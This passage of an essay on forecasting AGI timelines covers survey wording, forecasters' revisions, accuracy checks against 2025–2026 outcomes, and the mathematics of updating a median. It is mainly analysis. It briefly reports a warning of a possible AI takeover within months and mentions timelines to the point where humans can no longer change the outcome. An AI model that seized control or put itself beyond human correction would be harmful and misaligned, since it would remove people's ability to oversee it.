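LEAP's definition is strict because it covers every non-physical occupation. If AI reached the required standard in 95% of these occupations by 2032 but took until 2050 to reach it in the other 5%, AGI would count as arriving in 2050. The definition also excludes systems that a company keeps to itself, and it requires more than half of the panel to agree that the standard has been met.

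This helps explain why the panel's date is so much later than forecasts of automated coding or research. It doesn't explain why the date is also later than forecasts of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which has to beat top experts, not just 90th-percentile professionals, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI at about that level was 2030 in early 2026, shortly before the LEAP survey. The median expert's date for a fairly similar milestone was about 20 years later, so most of that gap is real disagreement.

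Wording has a large effect in the AI Impacts survey, where the dates for tasks (2047) and occupations (2116) are 69 years apart. The researchers' other answers don't fit together well either. According to 80,000 Hours, they gave a 25% chance that machines would be able to do every task better than people by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, even though machines that can do every task could also do that job. In the published version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was asked. Because the answers depend so much on the question, the 2047 date deserves little more trust than the 2116 date.

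LEAP has also had problems with wording. The Institute's article defines AGI as described above, but a footnote describes AI that beats "top human performance" on the "vast majority" of non-physical tasks, a standard that is harder to meet in one way and easier in another.

An earlier LEAP question asked which of three scenarios would best match AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that even the slow scenario was far too ambitious. It assumed more progress than was expected by an optimistic Wall Street analyst who thought general-purpose household robots were about a decade away. Anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no option that matched their view. If this influenced the answers, it made the panel seem to expect faster progress than it did, so better wording would widen the gap between the panel's forecasts and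 the 2027 forecasts.

### Who answers, and when

People who think AGI is near have more reason to spend their careers on it. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts forecasters who are unusually interested in AI. Samotsvety acknowledges that members who consider AI important may have been more likely to take part, and its forecasters discussed whether they were hearing too many arguments from one side. These people could still be right, since good arguments may have drawn them to the subject, but this selection makes their agreement less informative.

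Specialists may also publish earlier dates than they fully believe. In a reply to Toby Ord's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ryan Greenblatt said he usually states probabilities close to what he would think without deferring to other people. He does this to avoid "deference cascades", in which forecasters keep adopting one another's opinions as if they were new evidence. When he takes other people's views into account, his distribution gets a bit wider and his median somewhat later.

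None of the panels has clearly relevant expertise. An AI researcher can publish good papers on one type of algorithm without being good at forecasting the whole field. Superforecasters have proved their skill mainly on near-term events, and Samotsvety notes that its record comes mostly from questions settled within 12 months. But a lack of technical knowledge doesn't seem to explain LEAP's late dates, because its superforecasters expect both AGI and eight-hour tasks sooner than its experts do. Superforecasters' views have changed a lot since 2022, when 33 of them gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, under Metaculus's definition.

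LEAP's survey on AGI also closed about six months before METR reported, in autumn 2026, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. FutureSearch (2026), which tracks some well-known forecasters, found that everyone who updated between January and April had already moved to an earlier date. The LEAP experts moved much less. Over nine months, their average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-level scale of technologies. If the autumn's news affected them no more than that, their median for AGI is probably still decades away.

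### Forecasting from past failures

Some forecasters start from how long people have been trying to build AGI, which tends to give late dates. The simplest version uses Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. It treats each year of research as one attempt. After n failed years, the chance that the next m years also fail is:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

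AI research is usually dated from 1956, so by 2026 it had gone 70 years without producing transformative AI. The chance of it still not having done so falls to 50% after another 71 years, which puts the median in 2097.

Epoch AI describes a more careful version by the researcher Tom Davidson. The plain rule implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research, so Davidson starts with a much lower probability. He also considers counting attempts by the amount of research or computing power instead of by the year, which gives the recent boom more weight. His median was still after 2100.

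This approach is weak because it ignores what AI can do. Laplace's rule gives the same date whether the best system of 2026 plays chess or proves theorems. It is a useful check on enthusiasm when there is little other evidence, but there is now a lot. Samotsvety said its dates had become earlier partly because it had moved away from such methods and toward thinking through AI progress year by year.

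### Ord's case for a broad distribution

In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates, so forecasters shouldn't choose between the early and late camps. A forecaster with a narrow range would have to think it very unlikely that any equally capable peer sees the question more clearly, when on average half of them will. These peers also come from different fields, and nobody can properly judge all of their evidence.

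Ord adds that quoting only medians makes the disagreement look larger than it is. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions had similar shapes and overlapped a lot. Ord thinks averaging the three would be a reasonable approach.

Averaging two more recent forecasts with equal weight gives a median of about 2040, later than Kokotajlo's median and earlier than the LEAP experts'. By that year, Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026 reaches roughly 79% and the experts' overall forecast reaches roughly 22%. The combined chance passes 10% around 2028 but doesn't reach 90% this century, because the panel gives a 20% chance that AGI won't arrive before 2100. The two milestones aren't identical, but the result is close to Ord's own forecast for transformative AI, which has a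 median of 2038 and a middle 80% that runs from three to 100 years away.

Ord also thinks people in the two camps often emphasise different parts of similar probability distributions. Those who worry about catastrophe talk about the next few years because early arrival would matter so much, even if they think it is less likely than not. More cautious people say that transformative AI will probably take 10 to 20 years, and both views fit Ord's own distribution.

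His argument is weaker if one side has much better evidence. A forecaster who has seen a company's internal results, for example, has less reason to defer to a panel of economists who haven't. In his reply, Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years, and said deferring to other experts didn't make his timelines much longer. But his reply doesn't establish who is better informed, and many of the forecasters with early dates rely on the same few sources about Anthropic.

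Even a broad probability distribution should change when new evidence arrives. In the July interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord still thought that transformative AI was likely a decade away and that AI self-improvement might not work. METR's assessment of Anthropic came four months later and bears directly on whether self-improvement works.

### Four questions that could still delay AGI

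Wiblin lists four open questions that divide people who expect superintelligence by 2028 from those who think it is 15 to 25 years away. His own forecast is between theirs. In July 2026 he considered fully automated AI research imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but saw a very real chance it would take until the mid-2030s.

He doesn't know how many skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without people. Coding isn't enough. It might need the insight of an exceptional scientist such as Ilya Sutskever, or a huge number of fast but fairly ordinary AI researchers might be enough. If ordinary researchers are enough, the date would be much earlier, because companies can easily make more copies of them.

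Current training methods might also fail to produce some essential ability, such as learning from very few examples or having original ideas. In July, Wiblin was a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, so a lack of originality now looks like a smaller obstacle. The evidence on learning from few examples has changed much less.

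Wiblin is most uncertain about messy work, where nobody can quickly score the result. If training on checkable tasks also makes AI better at running a business or a research programme, companies may only need to do more of that training. If it doesn't, AI could become superhuman at programming but remain mediocre at management. Researchers have no good way to compare how fast AI is improving at the two kinds of work, so they can't tell whether the gap is closing.

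In experiments, AI models have become better at running businesses, but from a very low starting point. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an AI runs a vending machine with $500, the amount models finished with rose within a year from about $1,000 to about $10,000. The test's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. In San Francisco, Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a real shop, and its bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months. Much of this money went on rent, and plenty of people also lose money on new shops. Wiblin says he would change his view considerably if AI-run businesses began to compete successfully with human-run ones.

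The last question is how much faster AI would improve once it could do the research alone. The pace might only double if computing power limits experiments, or it might become 10 or 20 times as fast. One researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a PhD student a year a decade ago now takes an afternoon, partly because of shared code. Yet over that decade such gains only kept the pace of AI progress roughly constant, because the remaining problems got harder.

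METR's November report makes the low end of this range less likely. If AI has caused most of a doubling in the pace of work at Anthropic while people still direct it, full automation should more than double the pace. But if Karthik Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, full automation could still quite possibly have a small effect.

### Decades of adoption

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI and later of Mechanize, is one of the best-known researchers with long timelines. Ord cites Erdil's median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Erdil's more recent median for full automation is 2040, still well after the dates forecast by the AI Futures Project.

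Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* suggests that a crucial disagreement between Erdil and Eli Lifland is whether large benchmark gains will lead to wider effects on society. Those effects may be limited if AI needs new data from each line of work, though Lifland and his colleagues expect automated researchers to find ways around this.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, expect AI to change society over decades for a different reason. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, they divide the spread of a powerful technology into invention, when researchers create something new; innovation, when companies turn it into useful products; and diffusion, when people and organisations change how they work to use it. A breakthrough speeds up invention, but a hospital still has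 to test the product, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

In his talk slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades" and that the role of labour will change completely "yet mostly stay the same". He takes a similar view in his 2026 essay on the future of work. Someone could expect TED-AI by 2032 and still agree with him that offices will take decades to reorganise around it.

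Critics think the word "normal" hides how much change Narayanan expects. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* points out that he predicts broad automation of people's tasks and of growing portions of whole occupations. *AI is not normal technology* suggests that the "normal technology" idea is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if that is so, it doesn't show that adoption will be fast.

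Sales are better evidence on that point. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026, after growing for five and a half months at a pace that would multiply it 85-fold in a year. Customers can start paying for AI very quickly. But a firm that buys a coding agent can still take years to change how it makes decisions, so high revenue is compatible with slow diffusion.

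AI companies are an exception to the argument about slow adoption. They can use a new model in their own research as soon as they finish training it, without waiting for regulators or customers. If the largest gains come from research, slow adoption elsewhere would delay the effects on most jobs but would do little to delay more capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's timeline of decades is therefore more plausible for hospitals, courts and other institutions that control how quickly they change than for AI companies.

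## How are these forecasts revised, and how well have they done?

None of the large milestones has arrived, so nobody can yet check a forecast of 2032 or 2050. But some forecasters have for years published dated forecasts, which show how often they changed their minds and why. They and others also made forecasts for 2025 and 2026 that anyone can now compare with what happened.

### What moves a median

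A median moves later even if the forecaster learns nothing except that the milestone hasn't arrived. This is why the median of the illustrative lognormal curve moves from mid-2032 to early 2033 by the end of 2026. The forecaster drops the 6% given to earlier dates and splits the remaining 94% into two halves of 47 points, so the new median is the date when the old curve reached 53% (6 + 47). If there is still no news, the date keeps moving:

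| Date reached without the milestone | New median | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | mid-2032 | 7 years |
| End of 2026 | early 2033 | 6.1 years |
| Mid-2030 | late 2036 | 6.3 years |
| Mid-2032 | early 2039 | 6.7 years |

People often joke that AGI is always the same number of years away. This forecaster would deserve the joke despite making no mistakes.

New data can move the date much further. A forecaster might give a 10% chance that AI is on a fast path, then see a result that had a 30% chance of appearing on the fast path but only a 3% chance otherwise. The chance of a fast path and this result was 3% (10% × 30%), and the chance of a slow path and this result was 2.7% (90% × 3%). The probability of a fast path therefore rises to 3 ÷ (3 + 2.7), or about 53%.

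If the fast path gives an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 and the slow path gives 20%, this one result doubles the overall chance from 26% to 52% and moves the median to near the end of 2029. But if the result had a 10% chance of happening on the slow path, the fast path's probability rises only to 25%, and the overall chance only to 35%. After a surprising result, forecasters therefore argue mostly about how likely that result was if progress were ordinary.

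The same evidence can move two forecasts by different amounts. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's assessment of Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Such an intelligence explosion depends on whether the feedback loop can strengthen without more compute.

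Forecasters also rebuild their models, which explains much of the three-to-five-year delay to full coding automation in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

Sometimes the milestone changes as well. The AI Futures Project replaced the "superhuman coder" with the Automated Coder (AC), a somewhat weaker milestone that should arrive earlier. In August 2026 it began assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which also moves the forecast earlier for anyone who had allowed for a slowdown.

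The revisions of November 2026 are especially easy to mix up because they concern different events. Eli Lifland and his colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), while Dwarkesh Patel forecast AI as good as the best experts in every field. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz points out that people use "timelines" for all of these, and also for the time until humans can no longer change the outcome.

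### Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts

Greenblatt has given three probabilities for the same milestone by the same date, since the start of 2029 and the end of 2028 are the same moment.

| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | Full automation of AI research | 25% by the start of 2029, 50% by the start of 2033 |
| August 2025 | Full automation of AI research | 15% by the start of 2029, 45% by the start of 2033 |
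| April 2026 | Full automation of AI research | about 26% by the end of 2028 |
| April 2026 | Parity in AI research | 30% by the end of 2028, median early 2031 |
| August 2026 | Full automation of AI research | median around 2030 or 2031 |

He lowered the first figure after OpenAI released GPT-5. At the start of 2025 he had thought it plausible that AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon by August, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024, but according to Redwood Research's August post, the faster pace could have reflected a single jump when OpenAI's o3 came out.

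Horizons would have had to double every 96 days for AI to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. Greenblatt gave that a 25% chance, and he thought full automation would probably take more than another year after that. A reader asked whether he was overreacting to one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible.

The reader had a point. Greenblatt expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. From GPT-5's horizon to the 27 hours METR reported in November 2026, they doubled about 3.6 times in roughly 470 days, or about once every 130 days. At Greenblatt's pace, AI would have reached 27 hours in about April 2027. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

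By April 2026 he expected faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, partly because companies seemed about to use much more compute for training. He had previously expected progress to be slightly slower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both beaten his expectations. He didn't consider that a big reason to update, but then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again. He had also seen AI do very large software projects that were easy to check.

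Redwood Research's April post opens by saying that its estimated probability of full automation had nearly doubled, from 15% to a bit below 30%. A footnote gives about 26% for full automation, defined as the point where firing all the humans would slow progress by only about 5%. The 30% is for parity, a weaker threshold taken from Ajeya Cotra, so it and the earlier 15% refer to different milestones.

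Greenblatt says his numbers are unstable. He moved moderately toward later dates in the week before he published the April post. In the comments on Kokotajlo and colleagues' post about the AI Futures Project's April update, he first placed himself between Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland. After checking his numbers, he wrote that he was close to Lifland on both AC and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). He still gives exact figures because he thinks rounding them to the nearest 5% or 10% would make them slightly worse.

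His August 2026 median came before METR's assessment of Anthropic. He had expected a much smaller speed-up this year than METR found, so the finding should move him toward earlier dates unless he doubts it. He helped Cotra with the modelling for her November essay, but that doesn't mean he shares her conclusion that timelines should be much shorter.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland's forecasts

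Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their AC medians earlier in every update since December 2025:

| Published | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April post gives Lifland's previous median as early 2032, a few months before the date in the December post. In November they forecast SAR instead of AC, and both think it will probably arrive in 2027. An SAR can do everything an AC can, so their medians for AC can't be later than 2027.

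Kokotajlo and colleagues gave several reasons for the April change. They had switched to METR's newer set of tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. They had previously assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months, but now Kokotajlo assumed four months and Lifland 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC would need from three years to one year.

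A simple extrapolation shows roughly how much each change matters. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about an hour, and a working year has about 2,000 hours:

| Doubling time | Required horizon | Months until AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 69 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 50 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 44 |

The faster doubling moves the forecast 19 months earlier and the lower requirement moves it six months earlier, so most of the change came from the measured trend. However, Opus 4.6 influenced both the trend and Kokotajlo's judgment of what an AC needs. The full AI Futures Model gives earlier dates because it also accounts for AI speeding up research.

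The forecasters also considered evidence that doesn't go into the model. Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some AI company researchers they respect were still predicting that research would be automated even sooner. The forecasters gave these predictions only a little weight, since many other researchers expect it later.

The AI Futures Project has also published a longer record of their medians for AGI, by which it now means TED-AI:

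| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The early entries are approximate, and they don't all predict the same event. Kokotajlo's 2070 date is a guess based on the 30% chance he gave on Metaculus for 2040. His 2030 date was for a "point of no return", which could come before or after TED-AI, and the forecast he made in 2023 was for AI that could automate 99% of fully remote jobs.

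In January 2025 Kokotajlo's median was about two and a half years away. Over the next year he moved the date 41 months later, which left it almost five years away. On a lognormal curve as wide as the illustrative one, passing time would account for only about eight of those months. He thought progress was slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario, and the new model and his conversation with Greenblatt also influenced him.

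In 2021 Lifland gave late dates partly because he thought people who work on AI safety were biased toward early ones. He moved his dates earlier in 2022, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and again in 2024, partly because he was spending a lot of time with people who had shorter timelines. Those people may have had good arguments, but he could also have absorbed their view without any new evidence.

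A median can also stay the same while the reasons for it change. One reader of the AI Futures Project's record wrote that AI's success at competition maths had made some kinds of AGI seem more likely in 2026 or 2027, but that the models' uneven abilities had made other kinds seem less likely before 2030. The reader also now expected more funding for huge training systems in the early 2030s. The reader's median was still around 2032 or 2033.

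### How newspapers reported the January figures

When Kokotajlo and Lifland published their new model at the end of 2025, the *Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The *Independent*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* ran similar stories. Kokotajlo had moved his date later, but these stories compared the new model's medians with 2027, the year he had considered most likely when *AI 2027* came out.

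Kokotajlo's median moved by two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. The delay looks like about three and a half years if the new median is compared with the earlier forecast's peak in 2027. Several papers also mistook the dates on the AI Futures Model's website for his view, although the site labelled them as results for Lifland's inputs.

The forecasters wrote to each publication. One replied and denied that anything was wrong with its article. The AI Futures Project then changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default. Within three months both men had moved their dates earlier again.

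### Cotra's 24 hours

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. By March she thought her forecast was far too low, partly because Opus 4.6 had at least once solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and solved four of them reliably.

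Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours, though she thought METR might struggle to create tasks long enough to measure it. She also suspected that time horizons stop being meaningful at that length, since most software projects that take years are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

METR's November figure of 27 hours is far below that, so her correction may have made the forecast worse. But METR had switched to harder tasks by then, and the same models might have a much longer horizon on the old ones.

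### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The company meant AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do through a computer. Greenblatt's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research, autumn 2025) gives this forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

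Greenblatt would consider the prediction clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't automate AI research, remote scientific work at most companies, or the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He also worked out that if the prediction were on track, then by September 2026 AI would usually complete tasks that take an AI company's engineers many months, and the engineers would work about five times as fast. By December, AI would do all research engineering.

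Task lengths are far behind this schedule. Greenblatt halved METR's horizons to estimate how long a task AI could handle inside a company, which turns 27 hours into 13.5, less than two working days. The speed-up looks much closer to schedule, at least if the 12-fold uplift reported in Anthropic's informal staff polls is right.

Greenblatt's own forecast was also too slow. He extrapolated METR's trend to a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured an 80% horizon of just over three hours by May. His 6% now looks too low as well, because Lifland and colleagues think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and Anthropic's prediction could still come true if it arrives in the first half of that year.

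Even the result in July may be only weak evidence of who forecasts better. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive, he will have given that outcome 94% and Anthropic 50%, so the result will favour him by a factor of less than two. If it does arrive, the result will favour Anthropic by a factor of more than eight. Greenblatt likewise wrote that people shouldn't update too hard on one failure.

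### Todd's comparison

The broadest check so far is by Benjamin Todd, a writer and co-founder of 80,000 Hours. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by several groups, including his own answers as a LEAP panelist.

| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
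| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
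| AI solves a maths problem like the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most other people's but still much too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. By spring 2026, however, LEAP's superforecasters expected faster progress than its experts did.

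The mathematics forecast shows that a large survey can be badly wrong. More than 1,000 AI researchers took part, and the event came 28 years before their median date. Todd had given it a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd blames two mistakes for his low numbers. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought too much in percentage points. If a model's score on a hard test doubles from 2% to 4%, the same amount of progress might later take it from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

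He found company leaders only slightly too optimistic, saying that anyone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. That is a generous standard, since it lets a prediction take up to three times as long as stated. By the same standard, Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI in early 2027 would allow for its arrival between early 2027 and late 2030.

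The comparison has other limits. Todd chose which forecasts to examine, and he had already argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Maths scores, programming scores and time horizons all rose partly because companies got better at training models on problems whose answers can be checked, so the three increases are closer to one large surprise than to three separate ones.

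Forecasters who underestimated the technology did not underestimate its economic effects in the same way. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may even turn out too high.

### How fast is reality moving compared with *AI 2027*?

The AI Futures Project also compares actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that quantitative progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate was 70–90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

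The pace depends on how they combine the measurements. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Revenue has been higher than in the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But the scenario also had China bringing its AI companies together in a national project by the middle of the year, and as far as the AI Futures Project could tell in August, this hadn't happened.

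AI's effect on research is the most important measure for the scenario, and the hardest to grade. In August it was much further behind than the other measures, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of where it started. In November, after METR's report, they judged the overall speed-up from AI to be five months ahead. Little of that change can have happened in three months, so most of it must have come from better information or from METR's estimate being too high.

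An older forecast by Cotra shows how much one wrong input can matter. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted Scott Alexander's review of the forecast, in which he found that she had predicted spending and the price of computation quite well. But she had expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement, and 200% a year to a 243-fold one.

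### Do they change their minds too often?

Forecasts across the field have reversed direction more than once. Wiblin (2026) describes how short timelines "swept the AI world" in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and how forecasts then moved even later than they had been originally. In 2026 timelines shortened again.

Reversals alone aren't a sign of bad forecasting. Forecasters who can predict which way their probability will move on average should move it now, so a good forecaster's changes should be hard to predict. In the fast-path example, the 10% has a 5.7% chance of rising to 53% because the result appears, and a 94.3% chance of slipping to 7.4% because it doesn't. Weighted by those chances, the average is 10%.

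A long run of changes in the same direction is more suspicious. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median for AGI went from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. Passing time should have pushed it later, so he was probably reacting too slowly to each piece of news. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about November, arguing that people who needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying should have updated months earlier.

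One can also test whether a forecaster revises too much. A forecast that starts at probability p ends at either 0 or 1, and the variance of that outcome is p × (1 − p). If the revisions along the way are unpredictable, their squares should add up to the same amount on average. For Greenblatt's 25%, the variance is 0.19. The squares of his moves to 15% and then to 26% add up to only 0.02, so he could make many more reversals of that size before they suggested he was overreacting.

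Lifland's latest change is far larger. In the August forecasts he made with colleagues, he gave AC a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. That implies roughly 20% by the end of 2027, and less for SAR. Three months later he thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027. The square of a rise from 20% to just over 50% is about 0.09, while the expected sum of squared changes over the whole life of a forecast that starts at 20% is 0.16.

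One strong piece of evidence can justify a jump like this, and the rule holds only on average over many forecasts. But METR was very unsure how large the speed-up was, and its published report is heavily redacted. I think Lifland was right to move in the direction he did, but the evidence he could see doesn't clearly justify the size of the change. Mowshowitz, who also moved his forecast earlier, puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

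### How much does short-range accuracy support a long-range date?

A forecaster who predicted 2026 well has probably understood the recent trend. But a median forecast for when AGI will arrive also depends on how far the trend must go and whether it will last, and one year of accurate forecasts provides little evidence about either.

In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected almost the same thing in the near future. Their doubling times of four and 4.5 months would multiply horizons by 8 and 6.3 in a year. METR's margin of error is much wider than that difference, yet the two forecasters' medians for AC were two years apart. In August, their 10% dates for AC were January and June 2027, while their 90% dates were April 2030 and October 2070. It would take years to find out which of them was right about the slow cases.

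Forecasters can also end up judging an old forecast by a newer one instead of by an actual outcome. In August 2026, Lifland wrote that he was glad his April 2025 forecast for a superhuman coder had been 2030, because it looked more accurate than his model's date of late 2028. By November he expected an even more capable AI in 2027, which made the model's date look too late instead of too early. No superhuman coder had arrived by then.
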